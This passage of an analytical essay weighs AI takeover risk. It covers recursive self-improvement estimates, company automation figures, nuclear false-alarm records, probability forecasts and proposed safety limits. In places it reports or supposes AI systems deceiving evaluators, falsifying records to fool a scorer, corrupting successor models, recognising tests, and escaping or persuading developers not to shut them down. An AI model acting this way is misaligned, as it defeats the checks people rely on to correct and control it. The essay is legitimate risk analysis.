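| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | About 2.7 times | About 35% longer | 29 months |
| **1** | 2 times | The same | 12 months |
| **2** | About 1.4 times | About 71% as long | 4 months |

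When r is 0.7, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. When r is 1, it improves at a steady percentage rate. When r is 2, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would take only about 41 months in total, so, taken literally, the software would be infinitely good by then.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models believes this would happen. A curve can describe the early part of a process well and fail later, as exponential growth does for an animal population that eventually runs out of food. The early part could be dangerous by itself. With r at 2, the software improves by about 16% in the first three months. After six doublings, which take about three years, it improves almost sixfold in three months. Engineers who needed three months to find a serious fault would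 at first be studying something close to the current system, but later one that was far out of date.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the research needs only better software, but researchers also need computing power to train the models that test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about this limit. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, because small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones.

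Training also takes time, and Chan and colleagues report that a large run can last three months or more. Ord shows that if each cycle of self-improvement takes a fixed amount of time, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the improvements become. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for a fixed delay before new software starts doing research. The delay slows growth, much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor.

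The time each round takes may not be much protection. If three successive three-month rounds multiplied a system's performance by 2, 4 and 8, its performance would be 64 times higher after nine months. In Li and colleagues' model with delays, growth still outpaces any constant percentage rate when r is above 1. Companies could also shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

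Some tasks may resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues show how progress in one part of the work can stall when another part does not improve. Suppose a company needs two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total requirement falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles. It would only double even if the first process needed no computing power at all. They call the result a growth spurt. They also think AI may accelerate in tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but not in work where success is harder to judge.

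Other omissions could strengthen the loop. If AI increases a company's revenue, the company can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the wider economy in this way. One simple simulation fully automates software research and automates 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This shows that a weak loop in software might still matter if progress in hardware and investment reinforced it, though it does not show that growth would become infinite in the real world.

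### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If both triple in a year, r is 1. If software improves ninefold while research effort triples, r is 2.

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In the simple model above, an r of 1.2 would make each doubling take about 89% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, the series would end after about nine years. With an r of 1.9, each doubling would take about 72% as long as the last, and the series would end after about three and a half years. Using their own more detailed model, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster than today's within about 18 months of full automation, provided that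 r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

Cunningham and colleagues arrive at a lower figure, an r of 1. They take one estimate that algorithms became three times more efficient each year and assume that research effort also grew about threefold. Another estimate they list, in which efficiency grew tenfold a year, would put r at about 2.1 with the same growth in effort. They also lack figures for how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. The published data therefore cannot establish whether r is above 1, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down in the model.

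The higher estimates are also doubtful because past software progress took place while companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used for training. Some improvements to algorithms help mainly at large scale, so with a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have found fewer useful improvements or gained less from them. If so, the historical record overstates what software research could achieve without more computing power.

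### Diminishing returns and speed limits

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems will seek enough power to threaten humanity, and he also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. One of his reasons is that research usually becomes harder as a field matures. Economists found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects physical constraints and slow stages of the work to limit the pace of improvement, and he points out that enormous increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in what computers can do.

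The chip example supports Thorstad's claim that ideas become harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over that period while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r for chips would be about 5 on the measure used for AI software. There was no explosion because transistors did not do the research. For AI, much depends on how much more research a better system can do, and Thorstad's last point is a good reason not to assume that doubling a system's efficiency doubles the useful research it does.

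Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect the world outside the laboratory to limit how fast AI can advance. A company developing self-driving cars has to learn from driving on real roads, and it can add more cars only as the earlier ones prove safe. Companies in medicine and many other fields have to gather experience in a similar way, and in medicine faster computers don't shorten the time a patient's disease takes to develop.

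The AI Futures Project replies that such limits affect AI research much less. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers without waiting for hospitals or carmakers to adopt anything. A system that learned more from each example would also need less experience of the outside world, just as people need only a few dozen hours of practice to learn to drive.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about how soon AI could transform medicine, where trials and approvals take years. Their argument is weaker for work that an AI company can do entirely on its own computers, which is where recursive self-improvement would start. But AI research also involves slow experiments, so self-improvement wouldn't necessarily be fast.

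### What the companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most direct evidence on whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says that it used its own models to make the ratings and that it has not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

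These findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, so progress would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to cut the total time in half. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger, but a steep rise in the index does not by itself imply a steep rise in progress.

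Other figures from Anthropic are more striking and harder to interpret. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code, compared with a few per cent in early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues add that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But a long program may do no more than a short one, and more code may mean more to check. Anthropic also compared its models' judgement with its researchers'. Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the better research decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to measuring research ability than the amount of code does, although choosing between options is easier than thinking of them.

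OpenAI's figures mostly show how much its researchers use AI. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to spend so much on something useless, but spending is an input to research, and Li and colleagues stress that OpenAI's usage figures do not provide an estimate of r. OpenAI also noted that its computing power had grown over the same period and that people still had to steer the work.

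Anthropic and OpenAI have the best data, but they also have a stake in how people interpret it, because evidence of fast automation may attract investors and signs of runaway self-improvement could attract regulators. Outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

### Independent evidence

Outside studies have found less dramatic results. In a survey by METR, the AI safety organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence of current productivity.

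METR has also tested AI agents on real AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated a further 1% gain would take a person about 16 hours. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000. The agents have contributed only slightly so far. The test is narrow, and METR considers its estimate of human time very uncertain, but the test measures actual improvement in training rather than the amount of code or spending.

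Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to estimate how strong the loop is. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many test results into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at 1, progress would accelerate by itself only if each point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

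They then compared this threshold with the gains observed so far. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

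This is the best evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but the margin is uncertain. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and the engineers' estimate would just exceed it. An average also may not show a recent change. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points would have added about 41%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. Although they made their calculation independently of the companies, its most important number depends on the companies.

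Chan and colleagues also conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their paper is not independent confirmation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work, whereas Chan and colleagues mainly consider what would happen if AI did all of it. The loop could be too weak today but strong enough after full automation.

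*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for AI research that resembles k in a nuclear reactor. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and improvements compound when it is above 1. In this model, the number could pass 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could be rapid while the number was below 1. A year of impressive new models is therefore poor evidence that improvements have begun to compound, when companies were also spending far more on chips and staff.

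Li and colleagues estimate how long it might take to distinguish accelerating software progress from steady growth. They assume that improvements arrive at random and that better software finds them faster, and they use values of r close to 1.4 with an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. If each improvement makes the software 1% better, an ideal observer could detect acceleration after about seven months, with ten months left before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, the observer would need about 17 months, leaving less than two. They present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. A real observer would need longer, because the ideal one sees every useful idea as soon as it arrives and knows the initial rate of arrival.

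### How the loop could make other failures worse

Most safeguards that worked in earlier accidents took time. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, and Boeing then spent more than a year and a half fixing a design that did not otherwise change. If AI improved several times over during an investigation that long, the system could be out of use by the time engineers had a good explanation of it.

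Defences might also improve faster, because AI could help with safety research too. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in some areas, such as computer security, but they are more worried about biology. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus would spread by itself, while people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

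Faults could also pass from one system to the next. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors if it helped to build them. A fault could also spread by accident if each model writes the tests for the next. Anything the first model overlooks may be missing from its tests, and the next model may write tests with the same gap. Every generation would then share a weakness, as identical monitors do, although inspectors could still find it with a different kind of test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people's methods for securing and monitoring AI would matter much more if systems could fully build their own successors.

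### Does a catastrophe need the loop?

None of the three broad sources of risk depends on recursive self-improvement. A terrorist could misuse a model that people had designed without AI's help. A false warning could start a nuclear war even if AI progress had stopped. As Vold and Harris argued, a misaligned system could become dangerous if people kept making it more capable through ordinary research. Even if r is well below 1, companies could reach the same level of capability later by adding chips and researchers.

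Recursive self-improvement would matter most for how much warning people had. If AI took 20 years to surpass human researchers, people would have many more chances to see a clumsy attempt at deception, or a small disaster, than if it took two. They would still have to act on what they saw, and OpenAI had signs of trouble for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Recursive self-improvement could cause problems even if it never became self-sustaining. If AI made AI research three times faster and the pace then levelled off, there would be no intelligence explosion, but a safety review that now takes a year would have to finish in four months to keep up. Regulators who expected to update their rules every three years would have to update them every year.

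For now, people can still interrupt the loop, because it runs on chips in a small number of large data centres and stops if a company cuts the power or refuses to train the next model. Competition might make a company unwilling to do either, which is an old problem. A newer problem would arise if an AI system spread to computers its developers did not control, or persuaded them not to stop it. Whether a system would try this depends on its aims. A faster loop would not give it those aims, but it could leave people less time to discover them.

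## Whether the risk can be learned from failures and put in numbers

Engineers made most machinery safe by studying its failures. Boeing rewrote MCAS after two crashes revealed what the software could do, and analysts can use airline records to work out how often a sensor breaks. People who think AI risk differs in kind say neither method would work for a loss of control, because the first loss of control might leave nobody able to try again, and nobody can measure the frequency of something that has never happened. But nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other either, yet the US military counted its false alarms of an attack.

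### Counting false alarms

The American command posts had three levels of conference for judging a warning. Duty officers held a missile display conference when the sensors picked up something that needed explaining. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, he held a threat assessment conference with more senior people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would also include the president. Hart and Goldwater published figures covering 18 months.

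| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile display, routine** | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| **Missile display, possible threat to North America** | 78 | 69 |
| **Threat assessment** | 2 | 2 |
| **Missile attack** | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences were about real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit, and this produced a false report of a missile launch. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. The other two were about the simulated attack of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980.

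These records of near misses are unusually good, but they have a gap. The routine conferences all arose from something the sensors had detected or from changes to the sensors themselves. The two most frightening alarms came from false information produced by computers and communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record of such incidents before June 1980.

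There was one threat assessment conference for about every 37 possible threats, which gives a rough idea of how often an alarm got past the first level. Nobody can calculate a similar ratio for the next level, because there had never been a missile attack conference. The ratio could be one in 37, in which case the United States would hold a missile attack conference about every 14 years, or it could be one in 1,000, in which case it would hold one about every 375 years.

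### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through n years without a war is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still give at least a 5% chance of such luck is about

3/n

After 80 years without a war between nuclear-armed states, the 95% upper bound on the risk of one is nearly 4% a year. A risk that high would make such a war about 95% likely over the next 80 years. The record would be unsurprising if the risk were one in a million a year, so it rules out only the very highest estimates.

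NASA had this difficulty with the space shuttle. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger exploded in 1986. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe, so the flights could not settle the disagreement. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to the engineers' figure.

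There were near misses before the Challenger accident too, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident. He considered the erosion a warning that the engineers did not understand the seals, and said that surviving it before did not guarantee surviving it again. A near miss therefore makes people safer only if they find out why it happened.

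Airlines can show much more from a clean record because they have so many flights. Price assumes 100,000 flights a day, so 300 days without a serious accident would be enough to show that the accident rate was below one in 10 million flights. But we have only one world in which to observe nuclear peace, so it would take 30,000 years without a nuclear war to show that the annual risk was below one in 10,000.

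Another problem is that only survivors can examine the record. Imagine 1,000 copies of the world in which the risk of a war that kills everyone is nearly 4% a year. About 50 would last 80 years, and historians in all 50 would find no such war in the record. Survival is still some evidence that the risk is low, because it is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, but philosophers disagree about how strong that evidence is. The problem is worst for human extinction and less serious for wars that leave survivors. Near misses are useful because survivors can count them.

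### Carlsmith's estimate

No comparable count exists for an AI takeover, so researchers have to rely on judgement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six claims about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| **It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks that bring power** | 65% |
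| **There are strong incentives to build such systems** | 80% |
| **It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would** | 40% |
| **Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage** | 65% |
| **They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity** | 40% |
| **This is an existential catastrophe** | 95% |

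Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. That total partly reflects Carlsmith's doubt that anyone could build such systems by 2070. A reader who was certain that someone could, and who accepted his other five figures, would get about 8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Engineers multiply probabilities too. They might find that a reactor's pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and its backup once in 100. They can get those figures by testing many pumps, and if a figure is wrong, further tests will reveal the error. Carlsmith's 40% for the third claim, however, is his degree of confidence that a single claim is true. There is no set of similar cases in which the claim turned out to be true 40% of the time.

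Small changes in such judgements change the result a lot. Lowering each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points cuts the total to under 2%, and raising each by ten increases it to 12%. His own low and high values gave about 1% and 40%. He admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Carlsmith describes several ways the method can mislead. The fourth claim supposes that AI systems seeking power have done a trillion dollars of damage, which would mean that earlier warnings had failed to produce an adequate response. Someone who did not fully imagine this might give the fifth claim too low a probability. Dividing one nearly certain claim into four would also reduce the total by about a third if people hesitate to go above 90% on each. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims and again got about 5%, but he had become used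 to thinking in terms of six. The total also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the claims were false. On the other hand, most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about AI, and he thought this had probably influenced him.

### Forecasts by the same people

Individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI range from almost zero to near certainty. Grey and Segerie point out that many experts give no time period, and that some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of human power. Asking the same people precise questions about both AI and nuclear war would allow a fairer comparison of the two.

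The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, did this in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. These were the superforecasters' median estimates for the period to 2100.

| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| **Nuclear weapons** | 4% | 0.074% |

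The superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe of this size, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their view of which danger was greater therefore depended on the outcome. The AI experts were much more worried about AI, with median estimates of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and the two groups still disagreed after months of debate.

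The later accuracy of the experts and superforecasters does not settle their disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, it might have been no better at predicting events 75 years away.

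*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a survey in May and June 2026. It compares the risk from AI with the risk from all causes together, but gives no separate figure for nuclear war. If AI were only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert saw a 2% chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. If AI could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure was 10%, compared with 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, but only about 30% if progress was slow.

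Some respondents could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI, because they expected AI to be involved in everything. A nuclear war that began because officers believed an AI system's false warning could count as an AI catastrophe or a non-AI one, so the comparison depends partly on how people classify such cases.

The word "catastrophic" can also cover outcomes of very different severity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 areas of AI risk, and they gave 18 of those areas at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. The risks must overlap a great deal, or the experts had in mind something much milder than millions of deaths. The study did include financial and societal harms. Neil Thompson of MIT told the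 University of Queensland (2026) that risks of this size would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation, but those industries set their limits for events that are defined much more narrowly.

### Is AI risk speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk and nuclear war is not. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements resolved the question. When an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider misalignment speculative because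 the argument for this risk depends on disputed assumptions about how people will build and use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates such as Carlsmith's. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There are no similar past events and no precise model for AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as personal opinions expressed as numbers.

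The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war are not much better grounded than those for AI. A quarter of the forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the annual risk of dying in such a war. One nuclear conflict in 80 years gives a starting point, but no sensible forecaster would keep that figure if a leader announced an imminent nuclear strike. Learning whether China plans to invade Taiwan could also change the estimate for war, just as learning more about future AI systems could change the estimate for AI. The AI Futures Project accepts that the risk from AI is harder to estimate but calls this a difference of degree.

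Specialists in nuclear war rely on judgement. In a study by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. They believed that six policies, including a crisis communications network, would together halve that chance.

The AI Futures Project is right that estimates of both nuclear and AI risk rest mostly on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the two risks differ in another way. Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons work or that leaders could order their use, whereas researchers still dispute whether training will produce AI systems that try to take control. But this dispute is a reason to investigate the risk, as astronomers did with the asteroid YR4, rather than ignore it.

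Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will develop dangerous aims, and that the risk of catastrophe is 25% if it does and zero if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 5%. Someone deciding today whether to pay for a precaution has as much reason to do so as with a well-established 5% risk. The difference is that research might show the speculative risk to be zero or 25%.

The AI Futures Project compares dismissing speculative risks to how some people reacted to COVID-19 in early March 2020. The virus was spreading quickly, but these people thought a very bad pandemic was unlikely because predictions of one relied on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. One correct warning does not show how often such warnings are correct, but lack of proof was a poor reason to assume that the virus was safe.

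### The first critical try

Even if research can reduce the uncertainty, people may not be able to learn from the failure that matters most. Carlsmith later examined this argument in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He links the first critical try to when AI systems first become able to kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Developers can shut down and study a weaker system that misbehaves, but if a system with this ability misbehaves, there may be nobody left who can correct it.

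Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that aligning AI is so hard because developers must succeed on the first critical try. His example is the sigmoid, a complicated mathematical function that most researchers used in neural networks for decades. They needed years of trial and error to find that a much simpler function worked better. He expects that simple, reliable ways to align AI exist too, but that developers will not have found them in time. He does not consider any of the difficulties insoluble given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

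*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several replies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects developers to learn a great deal from experiments before that point. Sam Marks, another researcher, says, like Kraus, that clumsy deception may come first. Carlsmith adds in his essay that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough.

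Rehearsal may be a less reliable guide for AI than it was for the moon landing. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface, and the moon's gravity was the same on the day of the landing. An AI system might recognise a rehearsal and behave differently, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares distrust such trials.

Many forecasters expect smaller disasters to come first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 1% to 5% for a global catastrophe by the same year. Some respondents thought the smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time. The attack on Hugging Face may already be a warning of this kind.

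Carlsmith's earlier report says that a bad enough failure might lead governments to restrict AI, just as accidents led some countries to cut back nuclear power. It adds that such warnings might not be enough, because rapid progress or competition could hinder restrictions, and some misaligned systems might give no warning until long after their release.

Developers can also notice a warning and respond with a fix that doesn't work. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. Ofria then made the test harder to recognise, and they evolved to copy faster only some of the time, which let some of them pass.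 They did this without understanding what he was doing. He could keep changing the test because none of them could leave his computer.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes building safeguards to catch and correct misaligned systems, even if nobody has solved alignment. People could then survive early mistakes, as long as a safeguard detected the problem while they could still intervene. Carlsmith also recommends trying to ensure that no single AI system is ever able to take over. That would remove one kind of first critical try, but he thinks the other kinds would be harder to avoid if very capable AI agents worked throughout the economy.

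### How safe is safe enough?

Regulators of dangerous industries usually assess whether a design is safe before a disaster happens. According to Wasil and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years. The designers cannot test a reactor for that long, so they calculate the risk from the known failure rates of its parts. Regulators can later compare such calculations with experience. The world's power reactors have operated for a total of about 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores, or one for every 4,000 years of operation. None of those five reactors had to meet the American limit, but their record is a reason to treat calculated figures with caution.

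Wasil and colleagues want to apply the same principle to advanced AI, an approach they call affirmative safety. A developer would have to show that its work kept each major risk below a limit set by a regulator. Their example limits are a 1 in 100,000 chance of a widespread loss of control and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented concentration of power. They do not say whether these limits would apply to a year, to one model or to everything a company ever did, which would greatly affect how strict the limits are.

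In an article that grew out of a paper he wrote with Matthew Connolly, Price proposes aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that might threaten humanity. He assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in every 10 million flights. But it isn't clear what corresponds to a flight. If each use of an AI system does, and people use AI a billion times a day, the limit would allow 100 catastrophes a day. Allowing a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe for each year of AI use would be far stricter.

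Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall on people who dismiss the risk. Hospitals treat many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone with a heart attack is much worse. Wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity would be worse still. A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a disaster with a tiny probability. Price answers that the probabilities researchers give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that those figures mean anything.

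The proposed limits are so low that regulators would not need to settle on exact probabilities. Carlsmith's original 5% is 5,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for loss of control. Even the most reassuring figure from the 2026 survey, a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, is 80 times that limit. These estimates cover all AI rather than one developer, but the gap is still large.

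A developer would find it very hard to prove that it had met such a limit. Tests of a model's behaviour would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions close enough to real use, and a deceptive model might pass them all. Wasil and colleagues therefore also want evidence about what happens inside a model. They suggest giving developers a set of models that all behave identically in the test, some of them trained to ignore instructions when nobody seems to be watching. The developers would have to identify the deceptive models by examining only their internal workings. This would at least produce a measurable failure rate, but if the developers correctly identified 100 deceptive models out of 100, the upper bound on the share they might miss would still be about 3%.

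## Why the source of the risk matters for priorities

Developers can't yet prove that advanced AI meets a safety limit, so governments and companies have to choose safeguards without knowing how large the risk is. They also disagree about where the danger would come from. A faulty warning computer, a terrorist or a misaligned AI system could each start a nuclear war. Replacing the computer would remove only one of those causes, but stored food would help survivors whatever caused the war.

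### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: origin, scaling and endgame. Each stage has its own defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps the survivors of a global catastrophe from dying out. Three of the paper's examples show how to classify a risk at every stage.

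| Example | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A false alarm starts a nuclear war** | Accident: people foresaw the danger but did not intend it | Leverage: a few decisions release enormous force | Habitat: crops fail in a nuclear winter |
| **Terrorists release an engineered virus** | Malice | Cascade: the damage grows in many small steps | Vector: people carry the virus with them |
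| **An AI agent kills people to stop them interfering** | Unseen: its makers did not foresee the danger | Leverage: a sudden improvement makes it powerful | Agency: it sets out to reach everyone |

How to prevent a catastrophe depends heavily on the source of the risk. Engineers can prevent accidents with fail-safes and lessons from earlier failures, while preventing deliberate harm means combating extremism or restricting dangerous information. For unseen risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend searching for new hazards and making sure warnings reach the people in charge. They put the AI agent in this group because they knew of no algorithm that could behave that way. Many researchers have since described the danger, so it now looks more like an accident risk, although engineers still don't understand it well enough to design a reliable fail-safe.

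How to respond depends more on how the damage grows than on what starts it. The false alarm and the AI agent start differently, but in both cases a small action can have huge effects. Finding and closely guarding the few points where this can happen, such as an order to launch, could help against either.

Resilience usually doesn't depend on the origin of the risk either, but a hostile agent is an exception. A shelter protects its occupants from fallout whoever started the war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a hostile agent might get past this defence more easily, because an agent trying to reach everyone could work out where people would hide. If advanced AI is a new kind of hazard, the source of the risk therefore matters for resilience as well as prevention.

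The superforecasters' median estimates from 2022 also support this. They imply about one extinction for every 54 nuclear catastrophes and about one for every six AI catastrophes. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the superforecasters evidently expected people to recover from a nuclear catastrophe more often than from an AI catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

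p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any of the three halves p. Suppose c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 90%, which makes p 4.5%. Reducing c by five percentage points would cut p to 2.25%, but reducing e by five points would cut it only to 4.25%. They therefore advise comparing how often each number could be halved for the same money. When people have little chance of surviving the last stage, as they might against a hostile superintelligence, more of the money should go to prevention.

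### Shared and source-specific measures

A measure is shared if it works whatever the source of the danger, and source-specific if it works against only one source. Few measures fit either description perfectly, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Faulty warning computer | Human attacker | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longer decision time** | Helps | Helps | Helps somewhat |
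| **Independent confirmation** | Helps | Helps | Helps somewhat |
| **Incident reporting** | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat |
| **Hardened infrastructure** | Helps somewhat | Helps | Helps somewhat |
| **Replacing warning hardware** | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| **Alignment research** | No effect | May make misuse easier | Helps |
| **Limits on training** | No effect | Helps somewhat | Helps |

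The shared measures are weaker against misaligned AI because it could work around them. At NORAD, the satellites and radars exposed the false attack because neither could influence the other. An AI agent with access to both could make their readings agree. It could also falsify the records that incident reports depend on, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did to fool a scorer.

Even so, shared measures have the great advantage that people can agree on them without agreeing about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of biological weapons. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment hinders a terrorist who learned the method from a chatbot as much as one who learned it from a website.

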